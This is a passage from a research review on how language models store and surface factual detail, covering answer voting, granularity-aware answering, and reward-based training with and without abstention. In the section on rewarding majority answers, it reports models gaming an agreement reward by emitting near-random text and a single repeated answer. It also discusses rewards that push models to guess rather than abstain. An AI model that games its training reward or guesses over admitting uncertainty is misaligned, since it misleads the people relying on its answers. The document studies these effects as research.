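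A small gap also limits how far this kind of training can go. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat the gap as what drives improvement, so progress levels off as the language model gets better at answering and the gap shrinks. Their theory fitted their experiments in mathematics, but they didn't test it on facts. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on mathematics solutions that the models had judged correct, the gains ran out after two or three rounds.

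The models in that experiment also became less likely to get a problem right even once in many tries, probably because they had rejected some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. This didn't happen when the researchers filtered using the true answers. The same risk applies to stored details that a model seldom gives. Suppose a model usually gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" and occasionally as "Honolulu". A majority vote would pick "Chicago", but if the model can recognise that "Chicago" is wrong, training on its own judgements could make "Honolulu" its usual answer. The same training could eliminate the right answer if the model accepts "Chicago" and rejects "Honolulu".

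## What agreement among repeated answers shows about stored detail

Self-consistency samples many answers to the same question and keeps the most common one, without asking the model to judge them. The answers may also show how much detail the model has stored, because they can disagree about the day of an event and still agree about the year.

### Why voting works for arithmetic

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for problems that take several steps. They had models write out their reasoning 40 times for each problem, then took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They suggest this works because many correct lines of reasoning lead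 to the one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

There aren't several lines of reasoning that lead to a birthplace. When a model answers directly, each sample is a draw from the same probabilities, so a vote over many samples just picks the most probable answer, which greedy decoding often finds too. This may be why voting raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.0% in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on factual questions.

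*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, put each question to several models 100 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave 70% of the time was right about 70% of the time.

### Twenty birth dates

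Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958, which all have the right year but the wrong day.

| Level of detail | Most common value | Samples that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Day | March 22, 1958 | 4 |
| Month | March 1958 | 7 |
| Year | 1958 | 18 |
| Decade | the 1950s | 20 |

A vote on whole dates would return March 22, although only four samples gave that date. Agreement can't fall as answers become less specific, since any two samples that give the same full date also give the same year. One can therefore set a threshold, such as 16 of 20 samples, and use the most specific level of detail that reaches it, which here is the year.

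A model that had stored only the decade and picked years from it at random would almost never give the same year 18 of 20 times. The samples therefore reflect something more specific than the decade, which may or may not be true. But with only 20 samples, a model that gives "1958" 70% of the time would still give it at least 18 times in about 3.5% of such tests.

A model may have stored the day even if its repeated answers disagree about it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes gave its top rank to a correct answer that the model hadn't produced in 1,000 samples. Agreement shows the finest level of detail that the model reliably produces, which may be coarser than what it has stored.

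The method also needs sampled answers that contain detail. If all 20 answers were "the 1950s", they would agree perfectly but wouldn't show whether the model had stored the year. To test that, someone would have to demand the full date and check whether the answers still agreed. Pressure for a specific answer can therefore be a useful test even when the answer is untrustworthy.

### Grading and answering at several levels

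Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ to score answers like "1958". It adds true but less specific answers to about 12,000 existing questions. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the answers range from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. A language model wrote the added answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the answers were true, but a few were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about a singer's label.

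An answer's informativeness depends on its place i in the list, where the finest answer is number 1:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

Wrong answers and abstentions score 0. The constant λ sets how quickly the credit falls from one level to the next. If λ is 0.5, correct answers at the first three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG) samples several answers and has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. If the samples are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, a majority vote returns Hamburg, while DRAG returns Germany. If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, DRAG abstains.

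With greedy decoding, the medium-sized PaLM 2 gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions and true but coarser answers to about 5%. DRAG cut the errors to roughly 36% and raised the coarser true answers to 20%, with 7% abstentions. Telling the model it could abstain reduced errors about as much, but it then abstained on about 20% of questions.

By these figures, about 37% of DRAG's answers are correct at the finest level, compared with 45% for greedy decoding. DRAG therefore lost some correct detail as well as incorrect detail. Yona and colleagues report that it still raised average informativeness, but this holds only if a coarser correct answer gets at least about half as much credit as an exact one.

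DRAG's advantage was greatest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, the share of exact answers fell steeply, while the share of answers that were correct at some level of detail plateaued. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have stored coarser facts about obscure subjects rather than nothing. Some of the correct coarse answers could be guesses, since coarser answers are easier to guess.

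### When a false answer gets the most votes

Suppose "Honolulu" makes up 20% of a model's answers about Obama's birthplace and "Chicago" 35%, with the rest spread thinly over other cities. In a set of 20 samples, "Honolulu" appears at least once 99% of the time, but it appears more often than "Chicago" only about 14% of the time. With 100 samples, the chance that "Honolulu" outnumbers "Chicago" falls to about 2%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that this chance approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

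A grader who knew the right answer could find it in almost every set, but a vote discards it. Checking for agreement at a coarser level, such as country instead of city, would recover part of the right answer. If 90% of the samples name American cities, they support "the United States". But if the model wrongly answered "Nairobi" 90% of the time, its answers would agree on the wrong city, country and continent.

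Choosing the most common of a model's repeated answers can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this kind of voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model but raised its average from 34.2% to 36.9%. For the other model, it lowered accuracy on 66% of the problems and raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%. The average can rise because voting can add 60 points on a question where the right answer is the most common at 40% of samples, but can lose at most 20 points where the right answer makes up 20% of samples and another answer is more common.

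The right answer isn't always among a model's sampled answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models and took a majority vote over 16 responses to each question. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16 responses, so no method of choosing among them could have found it.

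Different models can also agree on a falsehood. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' combined vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

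Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separated stable errors from random ones by changing the prompts, for example by shuffling the answer options. Models scored 25% to 30% on both Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, models changed their answers to more than half the questions, although their overall accuracy stayed almost the same. On TruthfulQA, they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Methods designed to detect false answers mostly detected inconsistent ones, so they would miss the errors that models repeat.

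A false association of the kind Cheang and colleagues studied can be as stable in a model as a fact. Agreement among the model's answers therefore shows how consistently it repeats a detail, not whether the detail is true.

The opposite approach is to count knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer even once. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question 30 times and also varied the instructions and decoding. They attribute an error to inconsistent use of knowledge if any variant produces the right answer, though one right answer in so many tries may also be luck. For the median question with such an error, a Gemma model was right on 17% of the rewordings and a Llama model on 13%, so a vote would usually have missed the right answer.

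### Training a model to stop where its answers diverge

DRAG needs many samples for every question. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained models to answer at the supported level of detail straight away. Their main training data came from questions about when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died.

For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. They then rewrote the model's answers to state only that value, and fine-tuned the model on them. If no value was shared by at least 16 answers, the training answer was "I don't know". They didn't check whether the shared value was correct.

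The targets differed greatly between models. Repeated answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B agreed on the exact day for 1,318 questions and only on the century for 53. Those from Liquid AI's much smaller LFM2.5-1.2B agreed on the day for 89 questions and only on the century for 728.

A few more targets came from a recognition test. For questions such as who founded a company, Ellinger and Groh took true answers at different levels of detail from GRANOLA-EQ and compared each with 20 wrong answers at the same level. The model passed a level if it gave the true answer a higher average token probability than all 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. A random ranking would put the true answer first about 5% of the time for a single wording. They started from the least detailed level and kept the most detailed answer before the first failure.

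This test uses true answers from an outside source, so unlike agreement, it can correct the model's answers as well as reinforce them. It produced only 69 to 85 targets per model, mostly at the coarsest level, compared with more than 3,000 from agreement. Yet in LFM, the only model trained both with and without these targets, adding them raised accuracy on places from 37.0% to 47.6%.

Ellinger and Groh scored answers by how much they narrow down the possibilities:

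gain = log(starting range / remaining range) / log(starting range / finest range)

Each answer receives a score called utility. For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the most specific answer is a day. A correct year scores log(1,000)/log(365,000) = 0.54, a correct month 0.73 and a correct century 0.18. For places, the range is the number of possible cities, and a correct country scores 0.51. An abstention scores 0 and any wrong answer scores −1.

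Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if its probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + gain). The threshold is 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century, because a coarser answer gains less when it is right but loses just as much when it is wrong. If the model is certain of the year, giving the day instead is better only when the day is more than 77% likely to be right, which is close to the 80% agreement that the training required.

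The table shows average utility, multiplied by 100, on people not included in the training. "Capped" means cutting any answer more detailed than a fixed level, such as the year, down to that level. Ellinger and Groh chose the best level for each model after seeing the test results, which makes the cap hard to beat.

| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: capped | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: capped | Places: trained |
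|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The trained models did better than the untrained ones in seven of the eight comparisons. They did clearly better than the cap in three (Ministral's dates, LFM's places and Qwen's places) and clearly worse in one (Gemma's dates). The other four differences from the cap were within the margin of error.

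For Ministral, DRAG did better than training when the questions were about places, at 16.6, but worse when they were about dates, at −32.6. Gemma got its best result on places, 33.0, when a prompt asked it to give only as much detail as it was confident about. The same prompt lowered Ministral's score on places to −25.2, so a smaller model may be less able to follow such an instruction.

Much of the gain came from making fewer errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored the answers without a penalty for wrong ones, training lowered the scores on places for all four models, and Ministral's fell from 43.9 to 11.1 because it had stopped giving many true details as well as false ones. On dates, the scores without the penalty rose slightly for every model except Qwen.

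Agreement seems to have mattered, because training on the model's own answers wasn't enough. When LFM trained on its single greedy answers, rewritten in the same way but with their original detail, its accuracy on dates fell from 13.8% to 12.9%. Training with the agreed values as targets instead raised it to 58.2%.

Gemma's weaker results may come from errors it repeats across samples. All 20 of its samples gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, and so did the trained model, but he was born in 1893. The average utility and mix of detail of Gemma's date targets suggest that roughly three in ten were false or too detailed for the reference to confirm. The same estimate for Ministral is about one in eight at most. Requiring all 20 samples to agree would have improved Gemma's targets, but Ellinger and Groh didn't retrain it with a stricter threshold.

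After training, the models also gave coarser answers to kinds of question that the training hadn't covered. LFM, for example, had named Jean Racine as the author of Voltaire's poem *Henriade*, but after training it said that a French author wrote it. On these questions, the share of answers that a grader accepted at any level of detail rose by 11 percentage points for Gemma and by up to 33 for the others. But Gemma often replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. In comparisons that ranked any true answer above an abstention or an error, a fixed reply such as "written by an author" still beat every model more often than it lost.

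### Too vague or too specific

Limiting Ministral's dates to the year raised their accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%. On about 36 of every 100 questions, the model had the right year but added detail that the grader counted as wrong. A few of those details may be true, since the grader rejected anything more specific than the reference answer. Ministral was too specific by default, whereas the surfacing view starts from a model that is too vague. Pressing Ministral for a full date would achieve little because it already gives one.

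Jiang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily as they made answers coarser, but coarsening can't make a correct answer wrong, so higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model was too specific. Ministral's utility is better evidence, because it penalizes lost detail and still rose from −23.8 to 15.0. For Gemma's answers about places, the best cap was the city, the most specific level, so no amount of coarsening helped.

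Ellinger and colleagues found that, on average across four sets of questions, wrong answers were more specific than right ones (66.0 compared with 69.6, on a scale where lower means more specific). But the reference answers were also more specific for the questions models got wrong, at 45.8 compared with 59.4 for those they got right. So the pattern may arise mainly because questions about fine details are harder.

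The evidence for vagueness comes from settings other than question answering. Huang and colleagues had older models fill in a missing word, and Cohen and colleagues' argument is about how writers mention places in ordinary text. Ellinger and colleagues suggest that models answering questions often keep to the level of detail the question implies, even when they are unsure.

If that is right, the same model could be too vague when it continues a passage and too specific when it answers a quiz question. A direct test would sample 20 exact answers to each question and compare them with the model's usual answer. If the samples agree on the city but the model usually says "the United States", the model is vaguer than it needs to be. If the model usually names a day but the samples agree only on the year, it is too specific. Someone would still have to check whether the agreed answer was true.

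### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also use agreement as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the majority. The training used no answer key.

Rewarding a model for agreement among its repeated answers worked surprisingly well at first. Accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about twice its starting level with each of three training sets. With two of them, the peak matched the one reached by rewarding correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy that rewarding correct answers eventually achieved.

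After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. That answer won every vote, so it received the full reward. The same thing happened on an easier set when training lasted longer.

The early gains and the collapse both happen because the reward makes the model give its most common answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. When it is right, a single try becomes about as accurate as a vote. When it is wrong, the correct answer can disappear. In the earlier example, the reward would favour "Chicago" until "Honolulu" no longer appeared in the samples, and even a reward based on the true answer would then have no correct answers to reinforce.

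Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in several ways. They needed known answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems to decide when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they identified those problems only by the size of the majority. Taking the majority answers once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed gave similar accuracy without the collapse. Ellinger and Groh also trained on fixed targets from the untrained model.

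These reward experiments used mathematics, where a method that solves one problem can help with the next, but learning one person's birthplace reveals little about another's. A model could also reach perfect agreement on factual questions more easily by giving vague answers, since "Earth" is a true answer to every question about a birthplace. To push a model toward detail, the reward would have to be higher for agreement on a city than on a country, and it would be just as high if the city were false.

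## Rewarding correct exact answers

Unlike a reward for agreement, a reward for answers checked as correct could make a model more likely to give a right answer that it seldom gives. Whether it does depends on how training treats an answer that appears only once in many tries.

### One right answer in eight

Researchers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this kind of training. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a reward, and the method works out how far each reward is from the group's average:

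advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model is asked for Obama's birthplace eight times, and it answers "Honolulu" once and gives a wrong answer seven times. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives "Honolulu" an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If four of the eight answers had been correct, each correct answer would have got only +1. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rarer within its group. Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeating this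 process raises the probability of a correct answer above its starting level.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the probability p of a right answer is small, a group of G answers contains at least one right answer about G × p of the time. If p is 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight contain one.

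Tests can easily miss an answer that rare. The chance that 128 samples don't include it is:

(1 − 0.005)^128 ≈ 53%

Even if all 128 sampled answers to a question are wrong, the model may still occasionally give the right one, and training on the question repeatedly may elicit it.

This amplification applies to the questions used in training. If accuracy also rises on other facts, training must have changed something more general.

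### Short answers without reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, looked for gains on other facts. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt asked for a single entity, as concisely as possible, with no reasoning. Each model gave five answers to each question. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 1 if correct and 0 if not.

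They also removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question in different words. This took out 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. The table shows the percentage of the remaining questions that each model answered correctly with greedy decoding.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
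| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 |
| Preference training | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 |
| Reward for correct answers | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the reference answers. Preference training taught them to prefer the reference answer to their own most common wrong one. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from each model and trained it on a correct one, without using the wrong ones. None of these raised accuracy nearly as much as the reward, which added an average of 14 points on Natural Questions, 9 on TriviaQA and 6.5 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, many of them obscure.

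The gain doesn't depend on GRPO, since an older algorithm called PPO gave similar results. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5 72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 41.9% after training, well above the 72B model's score before training. The 72B model has probably stored more facts, so something other than storage must have been holding its score down.

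On PopQA, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers worked nearly as well as rewarding the models for producing them. Llama gained 6.0 points from supervised fine-tuning and 7.9 from the reward, while Qwen gained 5.1 and 5.3. PopQA repeats a few kinds of question, such as who directed a film, so the training answers may teach a model what a typical answer looks like.

On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5%, the reward changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models giving too few correct answers to reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other sets, where they earned plenty of rewards, also gained little on SimpleQA. The models may not have stored most of these answers.

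### Which errors the training corrected

Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question and counted how many were right. They then took the questions the untrained model had got wrong with greedy decoding and counted how many the trained model got right.

Training was more likely to correct an error when the right answer had appeared more often among the samples. On Natural Questions, it corrected about 52% of errors when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. Those last cases needed little change because the model was already right in more than half of its samples. Greedy decoding had missed the answer, as it can when probability is split among different wordings.

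Even when the right answer hadn't appeared in any of 128 samples, training corrected 6% to 13% of errors, depending on the model. The training had never rewarded these facts, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had stored some of them but hardly ever stated them. The 53% calculation makes this plausible, but the study doesn't estimate how many of these answers a model would get right by guessing.

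They also compared pass@k before and after training. With one or two samples, the trained models often did as well as the untrained ones with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the gap between them was much smaller. This suggests that training mostly moved probability toward answers the models could already give. The result is weaker evidence that the models knew those answers, because a model with 256 tries can easily get one right by luck.

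Majority voting, which here meant taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model, barely improved on greedy decoding, and varying the number of answers from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference. The reward therefore changed which answer each model gave most often, rather than only making the model give its original most common answer more consistently.

The researchers sorted the training questions by how often the untrained model had answered them correctly, then trained separate models on equal-sized subsets to find out which questions mattered.

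| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The hardest questions made up only about 18% of the training data, but Yang and colleagues say they drive about 83% of the gain. The gains reported for the three subsets add up to 184%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Training on any one subset must produce much of the same gain as training on the others, which again suggests that the model learns something more general than the individual facts.

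The hardest questions could be useful because training finds some of the rare right answers. It sampled each question 40 times (five answers in each of eight passes), so an answer with a steady probability of 0.5% had an 18% chance of appearing at least once. The reward on these questions did start near zero and climb steadily. Alternatively, some of them may have been hard because the model knew the fact but worded it in a way the grader rejected. In that case, the reward would have taught the model how to word its answers.

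### Wording and level of detail

People graded 200 of the answers in Yang and colleagues' study, half from before training and half from after. The grading model rejected all 80 answers that people rejected, so its true rate of false acceptance is probably below 4%, and the models hadn't learned to trick it.

But the grading model did reject answers that people accepted, and it did so more often before training (11 of 56) than after (5 of 64). Correct answers rose from 45 to 59 out of 100 by the model's count, and from 56 to 64 by the human count. Nearly half of the measured gain in this sample therefore came from answers that were easier for the grading model to accept. With only 100 answers at each stage, the human-graded gain of 8 points could be due to chance.

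If the grading model made errors at the same rates on all of Llama's answers, Llama's true gain on Natural Questions would be about 13 points instead of 16, and its 6-point gain on TriviaQA would disappear. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that the gain on Natural Questions is mostly real and the one on TriviaQA may not be.

Two other results count against wording as the main cause on Natural Questions. Supervised fine-tuning also shows a model how the reference answers are worded, but it added at most 2.6 points there. In another run, the researchers rewarded only answers that matched the reference text exactly. A model that needed only to learn the reference wording should have done well, but accuracy rose by just 1.4 to 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues think exact matches were too rare to give the models enough to learn from. Neither result rules out that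 the models learned what this particular grader accepts.

The grader's instructions also require an answer to contain all the important information in the reference answer, so a true but vaguer answer would normally earn nothing. Some of the corrected errors may therefore have been true answers that weren't specific enough, which is the kind of case the surfacing view is about.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure this, but someone could by scoring the answers from before and after training at several levels of detail, as Yona and colleagues did for PaLM 2. If only about 5% of these models' answers were true but too vague, as with PaLM 2, making those answers more specific could account for at most about a third of the 14-point average gain on Natural Questions. The rest would have to come from correcting false answers.

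### Training a model to reason for recall

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded correct answers that came after reasoning. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, giving 1 point for an exact match with a reference answer and half a point for a longer answer that contained one. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

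They scored the results by exact match and by a more lenient method. For the lenient score, a separate model picked out the single answer that the reply gave most confidently, and the reply counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer. This score doesn't penalise extra words, but a model can't raise it by listing several guesses.

| Questions | Exact match before | Exact match after | Lenient score before | Lenient score after |
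|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On every set, exact match rose at least two and a half times as much as the lenient score, so most of the apparent improvement was in how the model phrased its answers. The lenient score still rose substantially on TriviaQA, by 9.9 points, but it rose less on the sets that the model hadn't trained on. Its gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance.

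Training on the model's own successful reasoning, without further sampling, raised the lenient score on TriviaQA to only 63.8%. Training on the reference answers with no real reasoning lowered accuracy to about 26%, well below the 45% the original model scored when Ma and Hewitt prevented it from reasoning.

The trained model's reasoning wasn't obviously better. It was slightly longer on average (107 tokens, compared with 94 for the original model), but when the trained model corrected one of the original's errors, it often reached the answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on a writer called Abdul Hamid. The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt say that the model sometimes seems simply to guess more accurately, and they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate better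 guessing from better reasoning.

### Better guesses

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model recalled it or guessed it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, divide the chance of success into two parts:

P(correct) = r + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the probability that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and g is the probability that it gets there some other way. On a question with four options, g is about 25%. If only one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, even though a model choosing at random would get four right on average.

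When the researchers removed the extra weight for rare successes, a small model's score on multiple-choice SAT mathematics rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. On MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer itself, its score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. So the extra weight seems to hurt when answers are easy to guess and may help when they are hard to guess. The researchers didn't test closed-book questions, but the same distinction should apply there, because a model can often guess a film's genre or an athlete's sport but rarely the name of someone's spouse.

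Yang and colleagues found that training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on others, which suggests that the reward did more than teach models to guess the typical answers in that set. With SimpleQA excluded, Qwen's accuracy rose notably for every combination of training set and test set, and the other two models improved on almost every combination.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, controlled for guessing more tightly. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3 8B had answered wrongly three times in a row, and counted how often each question's subject and answer occurred close together in Dolma, a large collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occurred together, and tested it on 208 where they did so more than 100 times. The training questions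 asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres. The test questions asked about other things, such as composers, parents and capitals, so knowing the typical answers to the training questions would help little.

After training with a reward, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 1.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The model would probably have answered a few questions correctly on another try anyway, but that applies equally to both methods. This is good evidence that a reward can improve recall of facts the reward never covered, although the model still answered about nine in ten test questions incorrectly.

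The experiment has weaknesses too. The reward went to any response that contained the right answer, so the model could have learned to name several candidates. Dolma isn't Qwen3's training data, so the counts from it only suggest which facts the model had seen. If the model had never seen the training facts, it must have earned its rewards by guessing. More than a fifth of the training questions asked for a genre, which is fairly easy to guess.

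Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Yang and colleagues about why the reward works. In their experiment, rejection fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO (9.6%) when the model generated new answers for every batch of training questions. With a single set of answers sampled at the start, it reached only 2.4%. Yang and colleagues collected new answers only once per pass through the data, which may be why rejection fine-tuning did worse in their comparison. Training on newly generated answers may therefore matter more than penalising wrong ones.

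None of these experiments first checked which facts the models had encoded. A more direct test would do so with a method like Calderon and colleagues' sentence completions, then compare encoded and unencoded facts that the model was equally unlikely to state before training. If the reward mainly brings out stored facts, it should correct many more errors about the encoded ones.

### What happens to "I don't know"

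A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else is the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for teaching models to guess. Yang and colleagues' grader marked every response as either correct or incorrect, so it didn't separate abstentions from wrong answers. Llama's correct answers rose by 16 percentage points, so its false answers could have increased only if it had previously abstained on more than 16% of the questions. The prompt didn't offer abstention as an option, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained anyway.

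In GRPO, this reward gives a model no reason to abstain. If a group contains no right answer, "I don't know" and a false answer both get an advantage of zero. If one answer in eight is right, both get −0.38. Abstaining therefore never scores better than guessing, and it scores worse when the guess would have been right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in training, with abstentions falling quickly to almost nothing.

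Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, did count the two separately. They trained the same Llama and Qwen models on Natural Questions, but with a prompt that allowed them to abstain. All figures in the table except precision are percentages of all questions.

| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41 |
| Llama, 1 if right and 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 | 56 |
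| Llama, −1 for wrong answers | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | 34 |
| Qwen, 1 if right and 0 otherwise | 37.0 | 0 | 63.0 | 37 |
| Qwen, −1 for wrong answers | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 70 |

With the simple reward, Llama gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Questions it had abstained on could account for at most 6 of the 17.6 points it gained in right answers, so the rest must have come from questions it used to get wrong. Qwen, which had abstained on almost a third of the questions, gained 14 points in right answers but 18.5 in wrong ones, and its precision hardly changed. On an index that subtracts errors from correct answers, like the one Jackson and colleagues use, Llama rises from −17 to 13 and Qwen falls from −22 to −26.

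The same kind of reward doesn't always reduce Llama's wrong answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiments without search, it raised Llama's average accuracy across four sets of questions from 32.1% to 36.7%, but the rate of wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 63.3%.

A penalty for wrong answers fixes the incentive but can make models abstain too often. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, groups containing only errors and abstentions were much more common than groups containing both an abstention and a right answer. As a result, the models learned to abstain before they learned to recall. In one run with small batches, Llama ended up abstaining on every question.

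Their own two-stage method rewards an abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers is right. In the first stage, half of the training questions use the simple reward, so that the model keeps looking for right answers. After this stage, Llama answered 50.6% of questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 18.0%. It kept about two-thirds of the gain from the simple reward while making far fewer errors.

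The second stage applies the new reward to every question. It cut wrong answers to 16.7%, but it also cut right answers to 42.7%. Overall, about two-thirds of the answers that this stage replaced with abstentions had been wrong, compared with 38% of all the answers Llama gave after the first stage. Llama could therefore tell its errors from its correct answers to some extent.

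## Paying more for a specific answer when it is correct

A grader could accept true but vague answers and reward correct specific answers more. Cohen and colleagues built InFact around such a reward, and it is the most direct test of whether rewarding specific answers also makes a model more accurate.

### The price of a finer answer

The reward depends on an answer's level j, where level 1 is the most specific. A correct answer earns 1/√j, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. If an answer at level j has probability p of being right, it earns on average:

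p/√j − (1 − p) = p × (1 + 1/√j) − 1

That is 2p − 1 for the finest level and about 1.71p − 1 for the next. Moving from level 2 to level 1 therefore pays only if:

P(finer answer) > (1.71 / 2) × P(coarser answer) ≈ 0.85 × P(coarser answer)

A model that is 90% sure of Honolulu should name the hospital only if it is more than 77% sure of the hospital. If it is 80% sure, naming the hospital earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.54 for answering Honolulu. If it is 70% sure, naming the hospital earns only 0.40 on average.

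The table applies the reward to the invented probabilities for Obama's birthplace.

| Answer | Reward if right | Chance of being right | Average reward | Chance needed to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1.00 | 55% | 0.10 | 50% |
| Honolulu | 0.71 | 80% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Hawaii | 0.58 | 90% | 0.42 | 63% |
| United States | 0.50 | 97% | 0.46 | 67% |

"The United States" earns the highest average reward, even though naming the correct hospital earns twice as much as naming the correct country. "Honolulu" would need at least an 85% chance of being correct to beat it. A more detailed answer earns more on average only when the model is nearly as sure of it as of the vaguer one, so this reward is closer to the matching view than to a plain demand for specific answers.

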